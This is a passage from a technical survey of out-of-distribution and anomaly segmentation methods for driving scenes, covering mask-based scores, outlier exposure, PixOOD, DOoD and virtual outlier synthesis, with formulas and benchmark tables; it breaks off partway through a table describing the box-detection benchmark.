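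AEM and EAM differ in the order of two steps. AEM adds up the masks for each class and then takes the largest total. EAM takes the top class probability of each mask first:

$$\mathrm{EAM}=-\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,\max_{k} p_i(k)$$

For the edge pixel in the example, AEM is −0.48 and EAM is −0.93. The two scores have nearly the same AUPRC on real images, but EAM lowers FPR95 from 28.0% to 20.5% on Lost & Found and from 15.3% to 13.4% on Road Anomaly. The lower FPR95 fits with EAM removing false alarms at borders, which Grcić and colleagues also show in example images.

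Mask scoring still outperforms per-pixel scoring when both use the same backbone. On Lost & Found, AUPRC rises from 1.3% with per-pixel scoring to 20.8% with EAM on ResNet-50, an older convolutional backbone, and from 2.5% to 52.0% on Swin-L, a large transformer. With each backbone, the two methods have almost the same mIoU on known classes, so better ordinary segmentation can't explain the gain.

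Using more masks also raises EAM's AUPRC on Lost & Found, from 33.5% with 19 masks (one for each Cityscapes class) to 47.9% with 50 and 52.0% with 100. However, FPR95 is slightly better with 19 masks (18.7%) than with 100 (20.5%).

These ablations all use small validation sets, and their results don't always carry over to other data. On the private Fishyscapes Lost & Found test set, the same EAM method without outlier training has an AUPRC of only 9.4%, compared with 31.7% for Standardized Max Logits. The strong validation result is therefore weak evidence that EAM finds small obstacles well in general.

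### Smoother regions and quieter borders

Per-pixel scoring can give parts of the same moose very different OOD scores because each pixel has its own class distribution. In Mask2Former, all the pixels in a mask share one class distribution, and only the mask values differ between them. The training loss also compares predicted masks with whole annotated regions, which encourages smooth shapes. If no mask for a known class covers the moose, most of its body should receive a similarly high OOD score.

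RbA and EAM avoid false alarms at a border by adding the scores that both masks give a pixel, as with the edge pixel above. When Nayal and colleagues clustered the class scores of pixels, they also found ambiguous background regions where several classes have weak scores. Adding these scores makes the regions look more familiar.

The component metrics partly support the claim about fragmentation. Without outlier training, RbA has a mean component F1 of 42.0% on RoadAnomaly21, compared with 12.5% for image resynthesis. But coherent detections evidently don't require masks, since ObsNet, which trains a second network to predict the errors of a per-pixel network, reaches 45.1% despite a lower AUPRC than RbA.

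### When a known class claims the whole object

Sharing one class distribution across a region becomes a problem when the class is wrong. If a mask labelled "person" covers a moose with a value of 0.98 and a class probability of 0.90, RbA is −0.71 at every pixel, the same as in the middle of the car above, so the score doesn't distinguish any part of the moose from a known object. A per-pixel score might at least have flagged the antlers.

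Unknown pixels often belong to a known-class mask. *Maskomaly* (Ackermann and Sakaridis, 2023) reports this for more than half of the unknown pixels in Fishyscapes Lost & Found. Grcić and colleagues found a similar split on this dataset, where some unknown pixels have low values in every mask but many others have values as high as those of known objects.

On RoadAnomaly21, EAM without outlier training has an AUPRC of 76.3% but an FPR95 of 93.9%. It can find 90% of the unknown pixels while flagging 20% of the ordinary ones, but finding 95% requires flagging almost all of them. Grcić and colleagues attribute such failures to unknown objects that resemble a known class. Training with outliers lowers EAM's FPR95 to 4.1%.

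Outlier training doesn't solve the problem completely. Nayal and colleagues show tractors and boats that RbA partly classifies as known vehicles, and distant animals that it mistakes for pedestrians. It also labels a toy car on the road as a car. That label is reasonable from the image alone, since a car that looks small could be a nearby toy or a distant real car, so Nayal and colleagues suggest adding depth or scale information.

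Maskomaly tries to recover some of these objects by using queries that respond to anomalies. One part of its score flags pixels that no known-class mask covers, with a correction where two such masks overlap. The other part raises the score inside masks from a few selected queries. On the RoadAnomaly21 test set, Maskomaly has an AUPRC of 93.4% and an FPR95 of 6.9%, better than EAM and RbA without outlier training.

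However, Maskomaly does use labelled anomalies. Ackermann and Sakaridis chose the queries whose masks overlapped best with the anomalies in the benchmark's ten validation images. This selection doesn't change the network's weights, so "no anomalous data at training" is accurate, but it is easy to misread as meaning that the method uses no anomalous data at all.

### OoDDINO: separate thresholds inside and outside boxes

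*OoDDINO* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) keeps an existing pixel score and adds an object detector. Suppose the pixels of a moose score between 0.5 and 0.9 while a hedge scores 0.6. A single threshold either flags the hedge or misses part of the moose. If the detector draws a box around the moose, a threshold of 0.45 inside the box and 0.7 outside flags the whole moose but not the hedge.

The boxes come from Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from text descriptions. OoDDINO feeds it three additional maps from a segmentation network: the predicted classes, the entropy at each pixel, and how clearly the top class outscores the others. OoDDINO then rescales the OOD scores separately inside and outside the boxes, and two small networks choose a threshold for each region.

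The table shows the effect on RbA, here trained with outliers, and on RPL, another pixel method with outlier training. All values are percentages, and F1 is the mean component F1.

| Method | RoadAnomaly21 AUPRC | RoadAnomaly21 FPR95 | RoadAnomaly21 F1 | RoadObstacle21 AUPRC | RoadObstacle21 FPR95 | RoadObstacle21 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPL | 83.4 | 11.7 | 30.1 | 85.9 | 0.6 | 56.6 |
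| RPL with OoDDINO | 87.3 | 7.8 | 56.1 | 94.1 | 0.06 | 86.5 |
| RbA | 90.9 | 11.6 | 46.8 | 91.8 | 0.5 | 60.9 |
| RbA with OoDDINO | 85.6 | 7.7 | 54.9 | 94.5 | 0.05 | 89.9 |

The gains are largest for obstacles. With RbA on RoadAnomaly21, F1 rises, but AUPRC falls by more than five percentage points and the mean sIoU of the true objects drops from 55.7% to 46.2%. The boxes seem to remove false alarms but leave some objects less completely covered.

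Boxes help only if they are good enough. In an ablation on Road Anomaly, Liu and colleagues added the original Grounding DINO to RPL and treated everything outside its boxes as ordinary, which lowered AUPRC from 71.6% to 63.3%. Adaptive thresholds raised it to 76.6% with the same detector, and also using the uncertainty maps to improve the detector raised it to 87.1%. The method can still do worse on objects the detector misses, because the background threshold then applies to them.

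Every learned part of OoDDINO was trained on data beyond the known driving classes. RPL and RbA were trained with pasted outliers, Grounding DINO was pre-trained on a broad range of images and text, and the detector and threshold networks were trained on a synthetic anomaly dataset. The full system has 660 million parameters, compared with 168 million for RPL. It processes 3.5 images per second, so a car at 50 km/h travels about four metres between images.

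### Gaps in the road

*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) adds a search for obstacles to Maskomaly. One Mask2Former query consistently predicts the road, and a sofa in the middle of the road appears as a hole in that query's mask. The method traces the mask's outline, fills it in, and treats any part of the filled shape that the mask leaves out as a possible obstacle.

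Cars and pedestrians also leave holes, so the method checks each hole a second time. It crops that part of the photograph and passes it to CLIP, a model that compares images with text. The texts describe the 19 Cityscapes classes, for example "a photo of a normal car on the road". If CLIP gives none of them a probability above 0.8, the pixels in the hole get an anomaly score of 0.99. All other pixels, including everything off the road, keep their Maskomaly score.

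This check can catch an unknown object that has been mislabelled as a known class. A mask labelled "car" may cover the sofa, but the sofa still leaves a gap in the road mask, and CLIP can reject the label. The check can't help if the road mask covers the object, because then there is no gap. CLIP would also probably accept the label "car" for a toy car.

The table compares the method with Yan and Elger's own run of Maskomaly. The two SegmentMeIfYouCan rows use only the validation images, 10 for RoadAnomaly21 and 30 for RoadObstacle21.

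| Dataset | Maskomaly AUPRC | Maskomaly FPR95 | Road-aware AUPRC | Road-aware FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 17.2 | 35.7 | 67.4 | 11.2 |
| Fishyscapes Static | 53.1 | 40.9 | 65.4 | 31.6 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 94.1 | 2.8 | 92.8 | 2.9 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 88.5 | 2.8 | 93.2 | 0.4 |
| Road Anomaly | 73.2 | 28.9 | 75.3 | 28.9 |

The method searches only the road, so it helps most with obstacles there and hardly changes the results for anomalies elsewhere. Adding general texts such as "something unusual in a driving scene" raises AUPRC on Lost & Found to 75.0%. With these texts, CLIP no longer has to divide all its probability among the 19 known classes.

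Yan and Elger call 75.0% the best result on this dataset, but it is the best only among the methods they compare. On the same validation set, Grcić and colleagues reached 81.5% by training EAM with outliers, and OoDDINO reached 93.1%. The gain on Fishyscapes Static also depends on the baseline. Ackermann and Sakaridis reported 69.5% AUPRC and 14.4% FPR95 for the original Maskomaly on that dataset, both better than the road-aware method's results.

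The road-aware method needs no retraining, and its Mask2Former network learned segmentation only from Cityscapes. But CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, which very likely include many of the objects that count as unknown here. The method also reuses Maskomaly's queries, which Ackermann and Sakaridis selected using the same ten RoadAnomaly21 images that appear in the table. The scores above 90% on that row are therefore not an independent test.

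## Pixel detection with and without outliers in training

The large drop in EAM's FPR95 on RoadAnomaly21 came from outlier exposure, which means training a network with examples that stand in for unknown objects. ID-only training uses only the known classes. OOD is the positive class throughout.

### Borrowed objects in street scenes

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, introduced training with outliers for whole images and text. They trained detectors against a large auxiliary dataset of outliers and found that these also got better at recognising anomalies they had not seen in training.

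For street scenes, the outliers usually come from COCO or ADE20K, two datasets of everyday scenes with outlined objects. *Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2022) introduced RPL, which is trained on Cityscapes images with objects from COCO pasted onto them. The pasted objects can cover anything, so a giraffe might hide part of a road and half a bus. The giraffe's pixels become outlier examples, and the other pixels keep their usual labels.

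Some methods train the network to spread probability evenly across the classes on outlier pixels, others train it to output low logits, and others train it to predict an extra class.

### Entropy maximisation

*Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk, 2020) presented the method that led the SegmentMeIfYouCan results in 2021 under the name "maximised entropy". Chan and colleagues added whole COCO images to the training data instead of pasting objects. They removed images containing Cityscapes classes such as people and cars, which left 46,751. In each pass through the training data, they mixed 297 randomly chosen COCO images with the 2,975 Cityscapes images.

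Let $p_j(x)$ be the softmax probability of class $j$ at a pixel, $y$ the correct class of a known pixel $x$, and $x'$ an outlier pixel. With $K$ known classes, the loss is

$$L=(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log p_j(x')\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary segmentation loss. The second is lowest when all classes have the same probability, which is also when entropy is highest. With three classes, an outlier pixel with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has a loss of 3.08, while one with equal probabilities has a loss of 1.10. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms. At test time, each pixel's OOD score is its entropy.

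Chan and colleagues took trained networks and retrained them for a few passes over the data. The table shows the results in percent before and after retraining. The Fishyscapes images used here are 30 Cityscapes scenes with objects pasted into them.

| Network | Test set | AUPRC | FPR95 | Cityscapes mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ | LostAndFound | 46 → 76 | 35 → 9 | 90 → 89 |
| DeepLabV3+ | Fishyscapes | 28 → 81 | 18 → 5 | 90 → 89 |
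| DualGCN | LostAndFound | 36 → 51 | 30 → 12 | 80 → 76 |
| DualGCN | Fishyscapes | 7 → 38 | 46 → 21 | 80 → 76 |

The stronger network loses only about one percentage point on known classes, but DualGCN, a lighter network, loses four points, which is harder to call marginal.

The gains are smaller when counted in objects. On LostAndFound, the original DeepLabV3+ makes at least 1,242 errors (missed objects plus false alarms), whatever the entropy threshold. Outlier training reduces the minimum to 940. The paper's second step is a simple classifier that discards flagged regions likely to be false alarms. At the thresholds that Chan and colleagues consider acceptable, the classifier alone reduces the errors to 714, and both steps together reduce them to 598, so the classifier contributes more than outlier training. However, it was trained on labelled regions of LostAndFound itself, leaving out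 one region at a time, an advantage it wouldn't have in a car on a new road.

### DenseHybrid

A network that learns to separate known pixels from outliers may fail on unknown objects that resemble neither. *DenseHybrid* (Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić, 2022) illustrates this with a two-dimensional example in which the classifier accepts anomalies as known when they come from regions that the training outliers do not cover. DenseHybrid combines such a classifier with a model of the known data's likelihood, which on its own can give some anomalies a high likelihood.

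A small extra branch estimates the probability $P(\text{out}\mid x)$ that a pixel is an outlier. The likelihood comes from the ordinary logits, through the same sum as in the energy score $E(x)$. The OOD score is

$$s(x)=\log P(\text{out}\mid x)-\log\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{f_i(x)}=\log P(\text{out}\mid x)+E(x)$$

In a hypothetical example, the extra branch wrongly gives an unusual car a higher outlier score than an unknown object that looks nothing like those pasted into the training images, and the energy score corrects the ranking.

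| Pixel | P(out) | Energy | Hybrid score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 0.01 | −10 | −14.6 |
| Unusual car | 0.10 | −10 | −12.3 |
| Unknown object | 0.05 | −5 | −8.0 |

For known pixels, the loss rewards a correct class and a low outlier probability. For pasted pixels, it rewards a high outlier probability and a low likelihood:

$$L=-\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big[\log P(y\mid x)+\log P(\text{in}\mid x)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pasted}}\Big[\log P(\text{out}\mid x)-\log\sum_i e^{f_i(x)}\Big]$$

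Both parts of the score are therefore trained on the same pasted objects, so the energy only partly protects against poorly chosen outliers.

DenseHybrid has a lower FPR95 than maximised entropy on LostAndFound (2.1% against 9.7%) and on both SegmentMeIfYouCan datasets. Its AUPRC is slightly higher on LostAndFound and the obstacle dataset, but lower on RoadAnomaly21 (78.0% against 85.5%).

Grcić and colleagues also argue that ordinary mIoU does not capture most of the performance loss on known classes. To compute their open-mIoU, they set the threshold that finds 95% of the unknown pixels, relabel every flagged pixel as unknown, and then compute the IoU of the known classes. False alarms and missed unknowns both lower open-mIoU, which would equal ordinary mIoU if detection were perfect. On StreetHazards, DenseHybrid's mIoU is 63.0% but its open-mIoU is 45.8%. The gap measures imperfect detection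 rather than damage from outlier training, but it is far larger than the losses in the entropy table.

### PixOOD: a model of the known pixels

In *PixOOD*, Vojíř, Šochman and Matas (2025) reject outlier exposure on principle because, in their view, choosing stand-ins for anomalies means assuming what anomalies look like, which contradicts the idea of an anomaly.

It first divides the image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels and computes 1,024 features for each patch with a frozen DINOv2, a large vision network trained on unlabelled images.

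The second step reduces the features to two numbers for each known class. One is the class's logit from a small classifier trained on the known labels. The other is the distance to the nearest representative of the class. A single mean would be a poor representative, because a car's wheel and its windscreen have very different features. PixOOD therefore condenses the training patches of each class into up to 1,000 representatives $c_k$. The procedure resembles k-means clustering and minimises

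$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k} w_{ik}\left(\frac{\lVert x_i-c_k\rVert}{\beta_k}+\log\beta_k\right)$$

The weights $w_{ik}$ assign each patch to nearby representatives, softly at first and more strictly as training goes on. PixOOD uses unsquared distances because squaring them, as ordinary k-means does, lets a few outlying patches pull representatives towards them. The scale $\beta_k$ adapts to how densely the patches lie around a representative. The procedure moves any representative with too few patches to a random new position.

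The third step is a decision rule for each class. PixOOD fits a Gaussian to the pairs of numbers from known patches and, in place of outlier data, assumes a very wide Gaussian for everything else. The ratio of the two densities measures how familiar a patch is, and the rule rejects the least familiar patches while keeping the share of rejected known patches below a chosen limit. For example, if a road patch has a lower ratio than 98% of the road patches in training, its OOD score is 0.98. A threshold of 0.95 would reject 5% of the training patches. PixOOD calibrates the rule on its training data, so the false alarm rate on a new road may be higher.

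Averaged over three road datasets, AUPRC is 73.9% with softmax probabilities from the small classifier, 81.1% with distances to the representatives, and 94.8% with the full PixOOD method. The full method drops to 88.1% if it uses one mean per class. With 200 representatives, it reaches 93.0% using a soft version of k-means and 94.1% using PixOOD's condensation, so the number of representatives matters more than how the method finds them.

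The 2026 journal version adds a unified model, which uses the largest logit of any class, the distance to the nearest representative of any class, and a single decision rule. The unified model works better on full street scenes, while the separate rules for road and sidewalk work better when the evaluation covers only the road.

| Dataset | Area evaluated | PixOOD model | AUPRC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
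| Road Anomaly | Road | Road and sidewalk | 96.4 | 4.3 |
| Road Anomaly | Whole image | Unified | 84.1 | 10.9 |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | Road | Road and sidewalk | 93.6 | 0.5 |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | Whole image | Unified | 69.4 | 4.8 |
| RoadObstacle21 | Road | Road and sidewalk | 88.9 | 0.3 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | Whole image | Unified | 86.0 | 25.0 |

PixOOD also works on images other than traffic scenes. On MVTec AD, a dataset of industrial products with defects, it has an image-level AUROC of 97.0%, compared with 98.6% for the best method that also uses one model for all products. It came sixth on LaRS, a benchmark for obstacles at sea, but obstacles are one of the training classes there, so the result is weak evidence of how well it detects unknown objects.

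PixOOD learns which appearances are familiar rather than what makes something a car. It therefore flags open-roofed convertibles and mountains because Cityscapes contains neither, which is another case of confusing covariate shift with new classes. It misses errors of arrangement, such as two swapped cables, because each patch looks normal. It is also slow, taking about 4.7 seconds to process an image of 2000 × 1000 pixels.

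### What "no outliers" means

PixOOD never trains on examples marked as unknown. But DINOv2's training images, like CLIP's, very likely include many of the objects that count as unknown in road benchmarks. "No outliers" therefore applies only to the training of the OOD detector, and not to pretraining. The same is true of most segmentation networks, whose backbones usually start from ImageNet weights. Some early work on outlier exposure even used ImageNet as its source of outliers.

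Pretraining still differs from outlier exposure in that it gives the network no information about which objects will later count as unknown. Shoeb and colleagues compared several scores on the same DINOv2 encoder, with a segmentation decoder trained on Cityscapes.

| Score | RoadObstacle21 AUPRC | RoadObstacle21 FPR95 | LostAndFound AUPRC | LostAndFound FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 42.7 | 4.3 | 60.2 | 12.9 |
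| Softmax entropy | 42.7 | 4.3 | 36.9 | 14.9 |
| Entropy after training with COCO outliers | 81.5 | 1.0 | 85.4 | 1.2 |

So broad pretraining alone doesn't make simple scores work well. PixOOD's 88.9% on RoadObstacle21, also with DINOv2 features, suggests that the features already contain much of the necessary information but that simple scores don't use it. The comparison is rough because the networks differ in other ways. All of PixOOD's experiments also use DINOv2, so they don't show how well the method would work with an encoder pretrained without the unknown objects.

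Papers disagree on which methods are trained without outliers. Shoeb and colleagues list SynBoost as trained without them, while Vojíř and colleagues list it as trained with them. Vojíř and colleagues also point out that UNO, a recent mask-based method, uses synthetic anomalies even in the version marked as having no OOD data.

### ADE-OoD: 150 known classes

Road benchmarks have only 19 known classes, and their scenes look alike. *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond* (Galesso, Schröppel and colleagues, 2024) introduces a broader benchmark, ADE-OoD, which has 111 indoor and outdoor photographs and treats the 150 classes of ADE20K as known. The unknown objects include kites, pizza cutters and disc golf baskets.

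They also proposed DOoD, another method without outlier training. It takes features from a segmentation network and trains a small diffusion model on them. During training, the procedure adds random noise $\epsilon$ to a feature vector, and the model learns to predict that noise. The prediction should be good for familiar features and poor for unfamiliar ones. DOoD measures only whether the predicted noise $\hat\epsilon$ points in the right direction:

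$$e=-\frac{\hat\epsilon\cdot\epsilon}{\lVert\hat\epsilon\rVert\,\lVert\epsilon\rVert}$$

A perfect prediction gives −1, and a prediction at right angles to the true noise gives 0. DOoD sums these values over 25 noise levels, puts the sum and the energy score on the same scale, and averages the two.

The diffusion model processes each feature vector separately. If it also used neighbouring vectors, it could infer an unknown object's features from them, and the object would then look familiar. On Road Anomaly, a version that uses neighbours had an AUPRC of 67.3%, compared with 84.7% for the version that doesn't.

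Galesso and colleagues ran all the methods on ADE-OoD themselves, including RbA, which is older than the benchmark.

| Method | Basis of the score | AUPRC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | Masks | 66.8 | 82.4 |
| DOoD | Features | 63.0 | 36.5 |
| cDNP | Features | 62.4 | 39.2 |
| GMMSeg | Features | 47.6 | 43.5 |
| Maskomaly | Masks | 28.2 | 82.7 |
| Mask2Anomaly | Masks | 18.2 | 86.5 |

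RbA has the best AUPRC, but its FPR95 is more than twice DOoD's. An invented example with 1,000 unknown and 9,000 ordinary pixels shows how this can happen. Method A ranks 650 unknown pixels first, then 7,200 ordinary ones, then the other 350 unknown pixels. Method B ranks 500 unknown pixels first, then 1,800 ordinary ones, then the other 500 unknown pixels. Method A has the higher AUPRC, about 0.69 compared with 0.65, but its FPR95 is 80% compared with 20% for Method B.

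Method A has a higher AUPRC than method B (69% vs. 65%) because it finds more unknown pixels before its first false alarm. But to reach 95% recall, A must also flag 7,200 ordinary pixels, so its FPR95 is 80%, compared with 20% for B. The unknown pixels A misses hardly lower its AUPRC further, however low it ranks them.

The example images fit this explanation. RbA's scores are smooth within objects, while DOoD's maps are noisier and coarser, but in one image RbA misses an unknown object that DOoD partly detects. All three mask-based methods have an FPR95 above 80%, while all three feature-based methods are below 44%. A likely reason is that with a list of 150 classes, a mask is more likely to be given a plausible label for an unknown object.

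None of the methods is good enough to rely on. DOoD wrongly flags more than a third of ordinary pixels when it finds 95% of the unknown ones. A later method, from *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025), uses no extra data, but its AUPRC of 48.8% and FPR95 of 69.4% are both worse than DOoD's.

ADE-OoD doesn't settle whether outlier exposure helps. Galesso and colleagues note that methods trained with outliers are difficult to evaluate on it because they need suitable outlier data. Many COCO objects, such as beds and chairs, are known classes in ADE20K, so they can't serve as outliers.

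### Does outlier training generalise?

The evidence for training with outliers is strongest on road benchmarks, where several methods exist in versions trained with and without them. The table gives the AUPRC and FPR95, in percent, that Vojíř and colleagues report for whole images.

| Method | Road Anomaly, without outliers | Road Anomaly, with | Fishyscapes Lost & Found, without | Fishyscapes Lost & Found, with |
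|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAM | 69.4 / 13.4 | 69.5 / 7.7 | 53.5 / 28.3 | 82.7 / 4.0 |
| RbA | 78.7 / 11.8 | 85.4 / 6.9 | 61.8 / 18.7 | 66.2 / 6.1 |
| UNO | 82.4 / 9.2 | 88.5 / 7.4 | 74.8 / 6.8 | 81.9 / 1.3 |

Training with outliers gives the better result in every pair, though EAM's AUPRC on Road Anomaly barely changes. In the survey by Shoeb and colleagues, the six methods with the highest AUPRC on RoadObstacle21 all use outliers. But four of the top six on LostAndFound don't, including PixOOD, which ranks first. LostAndFound looks much like Cityscapes, so a good model of ordinary road may be enough there.

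Training with pasted objects such as giraffes can help a network detect a lost crate, possibly because varied outliers teach it a general notion of an object that doesn't belong to the known classes. *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues, 2024) makes the weaker assumption that a new obstacle will look more like known obstacles than like free road. Its method, listed as LR in the survey, compares each region that SAM outlines with 10,000 examples of free road and 10,000 of real obstacles, both from an internal dataset. It scores only the regions that SAM outlines, which probably explains its FPR95 of 100% on LostAndFound.

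The main objection to training with outliers is that a network may just learn what the chosen outliers look like. *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (2021), which introduced SynBoost, calls this the biggest shortcoming of such training. The clearest evidence comes from Chan and colleagues, who used the unlabelled objects in Cityscapes as outliers before turning to COCO. The network got better at finding such objects in new Cityscapes images, but its AUPRC on LostAndFound fell from 46% to 17%. Entropy rose on many ordinary pixels as well as on the obstacles.

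That experiment shows the danger of training with a narrow set of outliers. COCO is much broader, and training with it improved the LostAndFound result, so the objection is weaker for COCO. The choice of outliers may still matter. COCO has ten animal classes, and on RoadAnomaly21 maximised entropy was much better on images with animals than on those with unusual vehicles. This could also be because an unusual vehicle looks more like a car than a sheep does. Shoeb and colleagues note that little research has examined how the choice of outliers affects detection.

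Tests with pasted objects can exaggerate the benefit of training with outliers, since the test images resemble the training images. Mask2Anomaly, which trains with outliers, has an AUPRC of 90.5% on Fishyscapes Static, where the objects are pasted, but 46.0% on the real obstacles of Lost & Found. DOoD, which trains without outliers, drops less, from 79.3% to 64.4%.

Outlier training also doesn't prepare a network for new surroundings. ISSU, a benchmark of Indian driving scenes, compares networks trained on Indian roads with networks trained on Cityscapes, using AUPRC and FPR95 within the road region on single images.

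| Method | Trained on Indian roads | Trained on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| RbA without outliers | 92.7 / 77.5 | 62.4 / 99.1 |
| RbA with outliers | 95.8 / 1.7 | 76.1 / 68.9 |
| UNO with outliers | 94.0 / 1.2 | 66.3 / 90.8 |
| PixOOD | 93.1 / 4.3 | 92.3 / 5.1 |

RbA does better with outliers in both settings, so the outliers don't cause its decline on unfamiliar roads, but they don't prevent it either. PixOOD hardly changes, perhaps because the frozen DINOv2 features are less specific to German streets, but its advantage is limited to the road. Over whole images, the unified model's AUPRC falls from 50.5% to 26.6%, while that of RbA with outliers falls from 79.1% to 56.4%.

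*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that outlier exposure made a whole-image classifier better at detecting most new classes but worse at recognising known classes under covariate shift. If the same holds for pixels, a network trained with pasted giraffes could become better at flagging a moose and worse at recognising a car in the snow. Measuring mIoU on ordinary Cityscapes images would not reveal this.

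## Virtual outlier synthesis and the standard benchmark for boxes

Outlier exposure requires a collection of real objects from outside the known classes. Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), which Du and colleagues introduced for object detectors in 2022, instead makes its outliers from the features of known objects, but it does require retraining the detector. The test they built for VOS has since become the standard benchmark for boxes. ID is the positive class throughout this section, so FPR95 is again the share of unknown boxes that are accepted as known.

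### Making outliers from known objects

VOS starts from a Faster R-CNN detector. For each annotated object, it takes the feature vector $h$ from which the last layer computes the logits, a list of 1,024 numbers. It then fits the same model as the Mahalanobis score, with one Gaussian per class and a covariance matrix that all classes share:

$$\hat\mu_k=\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}h_i,\qquad \hat\Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}(h_i-\hat\mu_k)(h_i-\hat\mu_k)^{\top}$$

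Here $N_k$ is the number of objects in class $k$ and $N$ is the total. The features change during training, so VOS keeps a queue of recent objects for each class and updates the estimates at every step. The queue holds 1,000 objects per class for PASCAL-VOC and 300 for BDD100K, where some classes are rare.

A virtual outlier is a point sampled from a class's Gaussian that has a very low density under it. VOS draws 10,000 points for each class and keeps only the least likely one. Because these points are features, VOS does not need to generate realistic images, and the last layer can compute logits for a virtual outlier exactly as it does for a real object.

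VOS next computes an energy for every known object and every virtual outlier. Unlike the ordinary energy score, this one has a learned weight $w_k$ for each class:

$$E=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,e^{f_k}$$

The weights compensate for the uneven number of examples per class, and after training they roughly follow the number of objects in each class. A small network $\phi$ then transforms the energy, and a logistic function turns the result into a score between 0 and 1, where a high score means that the object looks known:

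$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{\phi(E)}}$$

The uncertainty loss rewards high scores for known objects and low scores for virtual outliers $v$:

$$L_{\text{uncertainty}}=\mathbb{E}_{v}\big[-\log(1-p(v))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big[-\log p\big]$$

VOS adds this loss, with a weight of 0.1, to the detector's usual losses for classes and box positions. It does so only in the last third of training, because the Gaussians are meaningful only once the classes are fairly well separated. At test time, the detector produces its boxes as usual and VOS rejects those with $p$ below a threshold, typically the one that accepts 95% of known boxes.

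### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the features have two dimensions, the mean for cars is (6, 0), the mean for horses is (0, 6), and the variance is 1 in every direction. For simplicity, the first feature is the logit for "car", the second is the logit for "horse", both class weights are 1, and $\phi(E)=E+5$.

The least likely of 10,000 points sampled from the car Gaussian typically lies about 4.3 units from the mean, where the density is one ten-thousandth of its peak. It can lie in any direction. The table shows an average car and two possible outliers, each 4.2 units from that average.

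| Point | Features | Energy | Score p | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average car | (6, 0) | −6.00 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Outlier between the classes | (3, 3) | −3.69 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Outlier on the far side | (9, −3) | −9.00 | 0.98 | 4.02 |

A threshold of about 0.35 would accept 95% of known objects here. The system would therefore reject an unknown object with features (3, 3) but accept one with features (9, −3), whose energy is lower than the car's. Training tends to correct this error because the loss on the far-side outlier is large.

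But changing the last layer can't fully correct it. Energy is a concave function of the features, so the energy at the midpoint of two points is never below the average of their energies. The car lies exactly halfway between the two outliers, so no choice of logit weights can give it a lower energy than both. The network $\phi$ can get around this limit by learning to treat both very high and very low energies as unfamiliar, which a straight line like the one in the example cannot do.

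*FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2024) describes another weakness of energy. If the features have more dimensions than there are classes, some changes to the features leave every logit the same. If the example had a third feature that neither logit used, a moose at (6, 0, 50) would have the same energy as the car at (6, 0, 0) despite being far from it, and no choice of $\phi$ could separate them. With 1,024 features and the 20 classes of PASCAL-VOC, the features can change in more than 1,000 independent directions without affecting any logit.

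Isaac-Medina and colleagues propose an extra layer that reduces the number of features and a training term that makes the logits respond more strongly in the remaining directions. They prove that such blind spots exist, but how many real objects fall into them has to be measured empirically.

### Do the outliers have to come from Gaussians?

Du and colleagues compared VOS with other sources of outliers, using PASCAL-VOC as ID and MS-COCO as OOD. In the table, mAP is the detector's accuracy on its known classes. Each range covers several variants of one method. The row without outliers comes from their main comparison.

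| Source of outliers | AUROC (%) | mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary energy score) | 83.7 | 48.7 |
| Images from a generative network (GAN) | 83.7 | 48.5 |
| Blends of two known objects | 61.2–64.0 | 44.3–46.9 |
| Features of known objects plus noise | 66.7–68.0 | 48.6–48.7 |
| Pure Gaussian noise | 86.0 | 48.5 |
| Candidate boxes that match no known object | 63.5–77.3 | 48.1–48.5 |
| VOS | 88.7 | 48.9 |

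Pure noise gives nearly half of VOS's gain over the ordinary energy score, so part of the benefit comes from training against almost anything outside the known classes. Outliers too close to known objects do harm, which is how Du and colleagues explain the result for the candidate boxes. Many of those boxes probably contain part of a known object. The same explanation may apply to the blends and the noisy features.

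Performance also depends on the form of the loss. Treating virtual outliers as one additional class raised FPR95 from 47.5% to 65.3%, and fixing all class weights at 1 raised it to 51.6%. A detector trained with real outliers from OpenImages, another large photo collection, had an AUROC of 90.2%, only 1.5 percentage points above VOS.

Du and colleagues also tuned VOS without real unknown objects, using PASCAL-VOC images with added speckle noise in place of OOD data. In that test, FPR95 rose from 54.7% to 76.3% when they kept the ten least likely points per class instead of only one.

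### The benchmark

The benchmark pairs each of two ID datasets with each of two OOD sources, for four pairings in total. PASCAL-VOC has 20 everyday classes, including sofas and sheep, and BDD100K has 10 traffic classes. Du and colleagues tried to select OOD images that contained no objects from the ID classes and checked them by hand, but later audits found such objects in some of the images.

| | PASCAL-VOC | BDD100K |
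|---|---|---|
| ID training images | 16,551 | 69,853 |
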